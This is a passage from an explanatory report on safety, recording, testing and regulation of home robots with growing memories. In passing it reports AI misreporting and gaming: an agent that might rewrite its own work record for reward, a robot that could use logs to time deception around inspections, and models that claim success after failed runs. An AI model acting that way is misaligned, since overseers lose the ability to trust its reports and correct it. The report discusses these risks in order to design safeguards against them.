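DeChant justifies the fourth principle by arguing that an agent rewarded for good results might change the record of its work instead of doing the work better. The paper therefore allows changes to a memory while it is forming but does not let the agent change it afterwards.

This rule would make a robot more dangerous if its memory were only a list of facts. The robot could see the knob turned on at 08:25 but be unable to replace the stored fact "hob off".

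The conflict mostly disappears if the harness keeps past events separate from the current state, as Liang and colleagues' memory system does. The history should be append-only, so that the harness can add entries but never change them, and the harness should recalculate the current state from it. ObsMem works similarly, and Gao and colleagues describe the same approach for a mug that someone has moved. They add that merely losing sight of a place doesn't invalidate a record about it.

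ObsMem calculates the current view from the newest entry. If someone called out "the hob's off" just after the robot had measured a hot plate, the view would change to "off", though with a warning label. For hazards, a measurement should take priority over a later remark.

An append-only history also doesn't stop the robot from adding something false. The harness can limit this by letting only the perception software write "observed" entries, so the planner's conclusions always count as inferences. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further by comparing a software agent's own account with records from three independent monitors. On a robot, the same comparison could check the entry "tray put away" against the gripper, joint and temperature logs.

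When a user deletes something, the history has to change. The harness could leave a marker with the time of the deletion but none of the deleted content, so that an investigator can tell a deletion from a gap in the recording.

### Residents and visitors

The owner usually controls the robot's memory, but the robot also records partners, children, cleaners and guests. DeChant warns that one member of a household could use the robot to spy on the others, and that companies and governments may also want its memories. The principle that people should be able to interpret the memories makes spying easier, because it lets an owner ask who visited on Tuesday afternoon as well as why the tray went on the hob.

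In *Learning to Forget* (2026), the user writes rules about which memories matter, and a language model judges each entry by those rules. One sample entry describes 52 minutes the robot spent in the kitchen with a named person. The user's rules determine whether the robot keeps the entry, and the named person has no say in the decision.

The best protection is to store only what the job requires. A robot can make a protective stop using a person's distance, without identifying them. The hob record needs an image of the knobs, and the harness can crop out the person beside them. A maker could have the robot leave visitors unnamed by default, show a light whenever it saves images, and let anyone in the room pause the saving without switching off the safety sensors.

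Some jobs require a robot to identify people. A robot that brings a grandfather his pills has to tell him from a guest, so it may need to keep a record of his face for as long as it does that job.

Leaving visitors unnamed makes their deletion requests harder to carry out, because the harness can't search for a name it never stored. It can search by time and place instead and, for example, delete everything from the kitchen between two and four on Tuesday. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks of private data from a robot's memory and deliberate tampering with that memory as threats. Strict limits on who can read and write the memory help against both.

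### An event recorder that the robot can't read

After an accident, investigators need a record that the robot can't change. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a draft open standard for a data recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Once the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The standard has fields for motor positions, images, sound, commands, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. It suggests saving movements every 2 seconds and images every 10 seconds or less often.

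This one-way flow fits DeChant's concerns well because it gives people a history for monitoring the robot without letting the robot use that history to plan a deception or learn when inspections happen. However, the robot also can't consult the recorder to explain itself. Winfield and colleagues want the robot to be able to answer "Why did you just do that?" but acknowledge that reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule.

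The suggested recording rates are too slow for some accidents. The Cruise taxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds before it began to pull over, so a recorder that saved movements every 2 seconds would almost certainly have missed the stop.

The draft also has no standard field for the memories used in a decision, although makers can add their own fields. An investigator might find the decision to put the tray on the hob but not the 08:00 entry that led to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) considers a model's complete inputs necessary for reconstructing an incident, and these would include any records the harness had retrieved. The missing field matters most when a wrong record is old. If the record was written three weeks ago and the recorder keeps only one day of data, the data from when it was written is gone. The recorder therefore needs to save a copy of each record, with its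 source, whenever the planner uses it.

#### What a recorder can settle

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The last 24 hours of data from the robot's recorder show that it kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, which it needed to detect falls. The robot had asked for help aloud, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The fictional investigators recommend a backup connection so that the robot can alert a maintenance engineer instead.

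*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident from February 2024 that tested a recorder with real equipment. Volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers, after which one of them, wearing a powered exoskeleton, fell while lifting boxes. Other volunteers investigated without knowing the script. Every recorded value dropped to zero at the time of the fall, which clearly showed a loss of power. The investigators couldn't establish whether the wearer had pushed his colleague earlier, because a fault had kept the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. A recorder therefore needs an alarm for missing data, or its owner may discover the gap only after an accident.

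### Deleting recordings without destroying evidence

Suppose a guest burns a hand on the hot plate at 08:40, and at 09:00 the owner deletes the morning's recordings. The owner may only want privacy, or may want to hide what happened. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed research questions about what a recorder should store, how long it should keep the data, and how to protect privacy. The later draft standard specifies data fields and recording rates but has no privacy rules.

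One solution is to apply different deletion rules to the robot's memory and to its recorder:

| | Robot's memory | Event recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The robot and, within limits, residents | Investigators, after an incident |
| Normal deletion | At once on request, with everything derived from the record | Automatic overwriting, for example after 24 hours |
| After an incident | Residents can still delete records | Anyone affected can have the recording preserved |

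The owner can then make the robot forget the morning immediately, while the guest still has a day to ask for the evidence. For software, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend that period if an investigation needs more time, and remove personal details from incident reports.

A visitor who asks for deletion remains on the recorder for up to a day, and the maker should tell people so. A shorter period would protect visitors better but would lose more evidence. Flight recorders hold 17 to 25 hours, while some car recorders hold only 30 seconds. That can be enough for a car because a crash is obvious at once, but a family might not discover a melted tray until the evening. The robot could preserve the recording automatically after a protective stop or a smoke alarm. No protective function triggers in the tray accident,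 so a person may have to preserve that recording.

Limits on how investigators use the recording would also help. In aviation, they may use information from a major accident investigation only to improve safety, and not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Residents would probably accept a recorder in their kitchen more readily on similar terms. (Legal duties to keep logs are a matter for testing and approval.)

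To reproduce the decision about the tray, engineers would need the same version of the model and a copy of the robot's memory from 08:25. Giving the robot the same task again wouldn't be enough, even with a complete recording, because its memory will have changed and its model may have too. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for software agents, points out that model providers change their systems without notice, so a second run is a new experiment.

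## Testing and approval when behaviour depends on history

To find out how a robot will behave at a particular moment next year, engineers would need the memory it will have by then. They can test it only with memories that exist today, and a new robot's memory is almost empty. Its owner will use it in that state for a few days at most.

### Two identical robots after a month

Suppose a maker builds two robots from identical parts, installs the same model in both and delivers them on the same day. One goes to a family with a toddler, and the other goes to a man who lives alone and seldom cooks. After a month, the weights of the two models are still identical, but other things have changed:

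| | Family's robot | Single man's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Hob on most mornings | Hob off every time |
| Rules it has derived | "Wait until the toddler has left" | "Trays fit well on the hob" |
| Standing goal | Keep the kitchen tidy, except the table | Keep the kitchen tidy |
| Body | Worn gripper pads | Pads almost new |

The second robot learned to use the hob as a shelf without being programmed to. It put a tray there once, recorded this as a success, and retrieved that record the next time it was holding a tray. The habit did no harm while the hob stayed cold, so a month of good results doesn't show that the habit will be safe on the first evening the man cooks.

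If each owner now asks their robot to put a tray away, the two harnesses add different records to the same instruction, so the same model may produce two different plans. A test of the family's robot is evidence about that model with that memory in that kitchen, but only weak evidence about the other robot or about the family's own robot six months later.

Engineers can measure how much of the difference between the two robots comes from memory by copying each robot's memory onto the other's body and running the same tasks in all four combinations. If trays end up on the hob whenever the second robot's memory is installed, memory is the cause. Dropped cups are due to the body if the robot with the worn gripper drops them with either memory. This test works only if a technician can detach the memory, and detachable memory is one of DeChant's four principles.

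### A test plan for a robot with a past

For a robot, Al-Tawaha and colleagues' snapshot test has to take place in a physical room, with several additions:

| Part of the test | In the kitchen | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks on several snapshots | The same 20 tasks with memory from the first day, first month and sixth month, and with none | Behaviour that gets worse as records accumulate |
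| A world that keeps moving | People walk past and a plate heats up while the planner computes | Late decisions, which RT-Safe's paused version couldn't record |
| Injected changes | A tester turns on the hob while the robot faces the sink | Actions based on stale records |
| Interruptions | A tester calls the robot away from a running tap, or withdraws its goal | Hazards it leaves behind, and goals that come back |
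| Human judgement | Inspectors examine the room without knowing which snapshot the robot used | Failures that the robot reported as successes |

Snapshots are harder to use with a robot than with an office assistant because a robot's memory describes a particular place. If engineers load the memory of a family's robot into a robot in a laboratory kitchen, most of its records about places will be wrong, and the test will mostly measure how the robot responds to the mismatch. Engineers can instead rebuild the family's kitchen, with the family's permission, or have robots work for months in test kitchens and take the snapshots there.

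The engineers also have to restore the clock. If they load the 08:25 memory a week later without doing so, the "hob off" entry would be a week old and an age limit of one day would reject it. The same limit would have accepted the entry on the original morning, so the robot would pass a test that it should have failed.

A robot should go through the tasks once with memory writing switched off, as the office assistants did, and then again with it switched on. Without the second run, the test can't detect one wrong record leading to another. The engineers reload the original snapshot after every run.

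Each injected change needs a matching run in which the tester walks to the hob and leaves it off, so that a robot can't pass by refusing every placement.

Human inspectors are necessary because *RUIBench* found that current models claim success after most of their failed runs. The inspectors should also return an hour later, because a tray on a warm plate may look fine when the robot leaves and a dripping tap takes time to flood a sink.

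#### More repeats or more homes?

Suppose a maker tests 20 tasks on five snapshots under four conditions and repeats each combination ten times. At 15 minutes per run, the 4,000 runs take 1,000 robot hours, or about ten days for four robots working nonstop. This is feasible, but the maker learns less than one might expect from 4,000 runs.

If the robot does no harm in any of the ten repeats of one combination, the true failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Pooling all 4,000 runs gives a much lower figure, but if the five snapshots come from one robot, the maker has sampled only one history. It cannot use more repeats to estimate how often other households would produce a dangerous memory.

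To estimate the share of homes whose memories could make the robot fail, the maker has to count each home as one sample. If the robot passes with memories from 20 randomly chosen homes, up to 14% of homes could still produce memories that make it fail. Getting this figure below 1% takes about 300 homes. After a few repeats of each task, the money is probably better spent on more homes.

### What 65,000 hours can show

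Makers often point to their robots' operating hours as evidence of safety. Suppose harmful events happen independently, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If the true rate were higher than this bound, more than 95% of such periods would include at least one event. For the 65,000 hours that Agility reports, the bound is 3/65,000 per hour, or about one harmful event in 22,000 hours.

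Testing for 65,000 hours without harm can't rule out a rate of one harmful event per 22,000 hours. At that rate, a robot working eight hours a day would have one about every seven and a half years, and 7,000 humanoids working the same hours would have about 940 a year. The 940 is an upper bound, so the actual number could be lower.

The calculation also assumes that there were no harmful events. Claims Journal gives the hours without any count of injuries or near misses, and the bound depends heavily on that count:

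| Harmful events in 65,000 hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | One in about 22,000 hours |
| 1 | One in about 14,000 hours |
| 2 | One in about 10,000 hours |

#### Which hours are comparable

$N$ in the formula counts only hours under conditions like those the claim covers. Earlier Digit robots worked behind barriers, so $N$ started close to zero for the Digit 5 working without barriers.

The work was also narrow. The previous model was best known for stacking plastic bins, and Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes many repetitions of much the same job. Automation World reports that Digit was available 98–100% of the time, but availability measures how often the robot was ready to work, and a robot with a dangerous fault can still be ready to work.

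Updates also make a robot's earlier operating hours less comparable with later ones. In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced batteries that last up to four hours. Its Digit 5 has a 90-minute battery that charges in nine minutes, redesigned legs, and a load limit of about 50 pounds, up from 35. A heavier load changes the robot's stopping distance and what happens if it falls, and a new planner changes what it tries to do.

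If a maker replaces the planner every month, even a large fleet gathers limited evidence about each version. A thousand robots working eight hours a day log 240,000 hours in a month, enough to bound the event rate at one in 80,000 hours. The count then restarts with the next version. Some earlier evidence still applies, such as stopping tests of an unchanged braking system, although the new planner may use the brakes in new situations.

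A fleet's total operating hours can hide faults that depend on accumulated memory, because most of a growing fleet's hours come from robots that are still new. Suppose a maker ships the same number of robots every month for a year. By the end, the first batch has worked for twelve months and the last for one, which makes 78 batch-months. Only one of the 78 is a batch's twelfth month. A fault that takes about a year of accumulated records to appear could be common among the oldest robots and still be almost invisible in the total.

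### A safety case for the kitchen robot

A maker can't wait for millions of comparable hours of operation, so it has to combine several kinds of evidence in an argument called a safety case. The maker divides one main claim about the robot's safety into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. It is mainly for vehicles without a human driver, but much of it suits other autonomous machines. The maker chooses its own methods and has to justify them, and independent assessors check whether the argument holds. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or require a particular sensor. It also has long lists of topics and common pitfalls, so that a team can't leave out a difficult subject without explaining why.

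For the kitchen robot, the main claim might be that it can tidy cold, unbreakable objects in a home with an electric hob, for up to a year, without unacceptable risk of injury or fire. A short version of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't hit or trap people hard enough to injure them | Measured stopping distances and contact forces; failure rates of the stop function; missed detections of adults and children | A heavier arm, worn brakes, or one unexplained missed detection |
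| It doesn't put plastic on a hot surface | Tests with a false "hob off" entry, a plate that is off but hot, and a covered temperature sensor | A different type of hob, or any melted object |
| A year of memory doesn't make it less safe | Fixed tasks on snapshots from 300 homes, some a year old | A new planner, new memory software, or a memory older than any tested |
| People can interrupt it and withdraw its goals | Interruptions at every stage of each task | A withdrawn goal that comes back |
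| The maker finds out when something goes wrong | Practice incidents, complete recordings, a working complaints line | An injury that the maker learns about from the news |

Only the third claim is unnecessary for a conventional machine. The evidence for it limits how the robot can be used. If the oldest tested memory is twelve months old, the argument doesn't cover month thirteen, so the maker has to extend the tests or remove old records.

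UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim to be false while the product is in use. They can reveal a problem long before anyone is hurt. For the second claim, the maker could count how often the temperature sensor blocks a placement that the planner had marked as safe. Suppose this happens once in 500 placements, and tests show that the sensor misses one hot plate in 1,000. The robot would then put plastic on a hot plate about once in 500,000 placements. At 20 placements a day, that would happen about once in 68 years in one home, which is too rare to measure by waiting for accidents.

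Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent. They may not be, because grease can cover the sensor, and it builds up fastest in kitchens where people use the hob most. The maker would have to test greasy sensors before relying on the result.

A safety case can also be elaborate but wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the fire hazard. The last column of the table gives some protection against this, because there the maker commits in advance to what evidence would change its mind. An assessor who actively looks for flaws in the argument gives more protection than the column does.

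### Widening the robot's use in stages

Since the first safety case rests on little real use, it makes sense to start with a narrow use and widen it as evidence arrives:

| Stage | People nearby | What the robot may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test kitchen | Trained testers | All planned tasks, with injected faults | Evidence under every claim |
| 20 homes | Adult volunteers, with remote staff on call | Cold, unbreakable objects, away from the hob | Three months without a reopened claim |
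| 300 homes | Ordinary households | The same objects, in the whole kitchen | Snapshots from these homes pass the fixed tasks |
| General sale | Anyone | The use stated in the safety case | Monitoring continues |

A maker should also let a small group of robots build up old memories before the rest do. If the robots in the first 20 homes always have memories at least three months older than any others, faults that occur only after a long history will probably appear there first. Twenty homes are too few to find a rare fault, but a fault that affects a quarter of old memories would probably appear in at least one of them.

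The same robots can receive software updates first. A new planner has to work with records that an older one wrote, and it may interpret them differently. For example, the old planner may have written "hob clear" when nothing was on the hob, but the new one may read this as meaning that the hob is safe to use. Reversing the update may not fix the problem, because the new planner will have added its own records. The maker therefore needs to save a copy of the memory before each update, though restoring it would also bring back outdated facts.

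#### Reporting incidents

An accident report should include the recording and a copy of the robot's memory from the time. Makers should also report near misses, such as when the sensor stopped a tray just above a hot plate.

Other robots of the same type will have different memories, so the maker may not be able to reproduce the accident on them directly. It can still recreate the situation by letting each test robot record that the hob is off, then turning the hob on without the robot detecting it. Sharing that test with other makers would protect more people than sharing the record "hob off".

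Makers have reasons to leave embarrassing details out of their reports. US regulators require companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving systems, but Cruise's report on its San Francisco crash omitted that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. An authority that can obtain the original recordings depends less on the maker's account.

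### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Claims Journal reports that Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, so its humanoids could be among the first to come under the new rules.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, gives several reasons for replacing the directive. Software updates can change a machine's behaviour after sale, manufacturers may struggle to assess the risks of machine learning beforehand, and the old rules assumed that every mobile machine had a driver or operator.

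Under the Regulation, the manufacturer assesses the risks, documents the design, declares that the machine meets the essential safety requirements, and attaches the CE mark. Most machines don't need approval from an outside body. Standards are voluntary, but a machine that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A draft such as ISO 25785-1 can guide a designer but doesn't create this presumption.

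#### Does it cover a home robot?

The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, so it doesn't apply to a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The definitions don't make clear whether a humanoid that tidies kitchens is a household appliance. The argument for excluding the same robot would be much weaker if it worked in a hotel kitchen. A maker of home robots needs an answer from the authorities to know which approval procedure to follow.

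#### Limits on machines that change

Several requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. For a robot that the Regulation covers, they would probably have these consequences:

| Requirement | Consequence for the kitchen robot |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment includes hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale | The maker has to consider a robot with a year of records |
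| The machine doesn't act beyond its defined task and movement space | "Keep the kitchen tidy" needs a precise boundary |
| It is possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe | Someone has to be able to correct a dangerous record or rule |
| Where relevant, the machine explains to operators what it is going to do and why | The robot might announce that it is about to use the hob |

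Under a separate requirement for all machines, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A robot that learned to ignore its distance limit because nobody had ever been hurt would violate this requirement.

#### Supervision from a distance

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without permanent interaction by an operator. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside a protected zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both.

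Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. That person doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. If the home's internet connection fails, the kitchen robot might therefore have to stop without dropping what it is holding.

The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. They must be able to see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working. An owner who gets an alert at the office could stop the robot, but would probably not be allowed to use the function to make it lift the tray off the hob. The alerts also depend on the robot recognising a dangerous situation, which it failed to do in the tray accident.

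#### What the logs contain

A machine must be able to keep a record of interventions and of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year.

Both logs are only for showing an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. They are narrower than the event recorder that Winfield and colleagues proposed. A log that met the one-year duty would include a decision to make a protective stop, but it might omit the planner's choice of the hob and the 08:00 entry that led to it. This clause also gives the guest with the burnt hand no right to the log. A maker who wants to explain such accidents has to record more than the law requires, while respecting residents' privacy.

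A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine doesn't meet the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities immediately.

### Does a growing memory make a robot "self-evolving"?

The Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they ensure a safety function, and the assessment covers only those systems. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training, and whether it covers a robot whose weights stay fixed while its memory grows.

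The introductory notes to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) support both a narrow and a broad reading of the law. One note exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed automated functions. A network with fixed weights can no longer learn, which favours the narrow reading. Another note justifies outside assessment by the opacity of the systems being assessed and their dependence on data. Both concerns apply just as much to a fixed network, which favours the broad reading.

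Intertek (2025) favours the broad reading, which would include even a network that stopped learning before sale, because its behaviour came from training. Intertek sells testing and certification services, so it would benefit if this reading prevailed. But a maker that chooses the narrow reading risks having an authority disagree.

A growing memory strengthens the case for calling a robot self-evolving. The term refers to behaviour, and the single man's robot changed its behaviour when it began putting trays on the hob, with no change to its weights. The best counterargument is that saving a record isn't machine learning, since otherwise every machine with a log would count. It seems reasonable to draw the line at whether stored experience changes what the machine does, which would include a robot that derives rules from its own records but exclude a machine that never reads its log.

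Even under that reading, an outside body wouldn't necessarily examine the planner:

| System | Does it ensure a safety function? | Outside assessment as a self-evolving system? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller with fixed, hand-written rules | Yes | No |
| Person detector with fixed weights | Yes | Disputed |
| Person detector that adapts to each household | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a growing memory | No, if the maker gives it no safety role | No |
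| Hob check that relies on learned or stored temperatures | Yes | Probably, if machine learning is involved |

(The second column matters most. Other rules can still require an outside assessment of the first system, for example if no suitable harmonised standard covers it.)

The Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that affects safety, and that calls for certain new protective measures. A growing memory doesn't automatically qualify, because a manufacturer who sells a robot with a memory has planned for it to grow. The original risk assessment therefore has to cover that growth, and the manufacturer needs the tests on older snapshots to do this.

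Official guidance may settle some of this, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission released four chapters of its guide in the autumn of 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. As of 11 November, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the part on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

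### How the AI Act now applies

The EU's AI Act, a general law from 2024, originally placed its own duties on high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026, and most of those duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

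The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, logging, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Companies must report most serious incidents within 15 days under the Act. The Commission hasn't yet set the exact duties for robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk organisation, argues that the change is meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German occupational safety body, notes that the machinery change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

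The duties will cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) link this status to a system's relevance for safety and to whether the law requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". An AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only automation, convenience or user assistance don't count.

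A kitchen robot's person detector would probably meet this definition, but its planner might not. The strictest duties could then apply to the detector, which helps prevent collisions, but not to the planner, which put the tray on the hob. However, the classification depends on the purpose the maker gives the planner. If the maker's safety case relies on the planner to keep plastic away from hot plates, the maker can hardly tell an authority that it has no safety function.

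A home robot that counts as a household appliance could come under different laws from an identical robot in a hotel, because radio equipment stayed on the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For product-related systems, those duties start on 2 August 2028 and apply only if the system meets the conditions for high-risk status.

### China and the United States

China is building its rules around detailed technical standards for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to complete at least 100 of them by 2028, covering subjects such as capability tests, safety and ethics. Under Chinese law, products must meet mandatory standards, while recommended ones are usually voluntary. The nine mandatory humanoid standards that the industry ministry proposed in December 2026 could therefore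 matter more for approval than many more recommended ones.

The draft plan would also give humanoids unique identifiers and grade their capabilities. An identifier would help investigators connect an accident with a particular robot, but they would also need to know which model and memory it had at the time. A grade from a test on a new robot would describe the robot only as it was before it had a history. Deployment is also moving faster than the standards. A government programme that began in June 2026 aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units, but the first six national standards don't take effect until April 2027.

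The United States does not generally require federal approval before a robot is sold, except in special areas such as medical devices. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but the workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. Voluntary standards such as UL 4600 and the American version of ISO 10218 cover some of what federal rules leave out, and injured people can sue.

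Reporting duties also depend on where the robot works. A US employer must report a worker's death within 8 hours, and an amputation or a stay in hospital within 24. A company that sells a consumer product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Neither rule requires anyone to preserve the robot's memory.

Testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee argues for using more robots, with Agility among its examples, but acknowledges that "safety often lags behind technical ability", as it did with self-driving vehicles. The testimony has no legal force. For now, an American maker can sell a kitchen robot after testing it only with an empty memory, and would probably have to defend that decision in court if someone were hurt.
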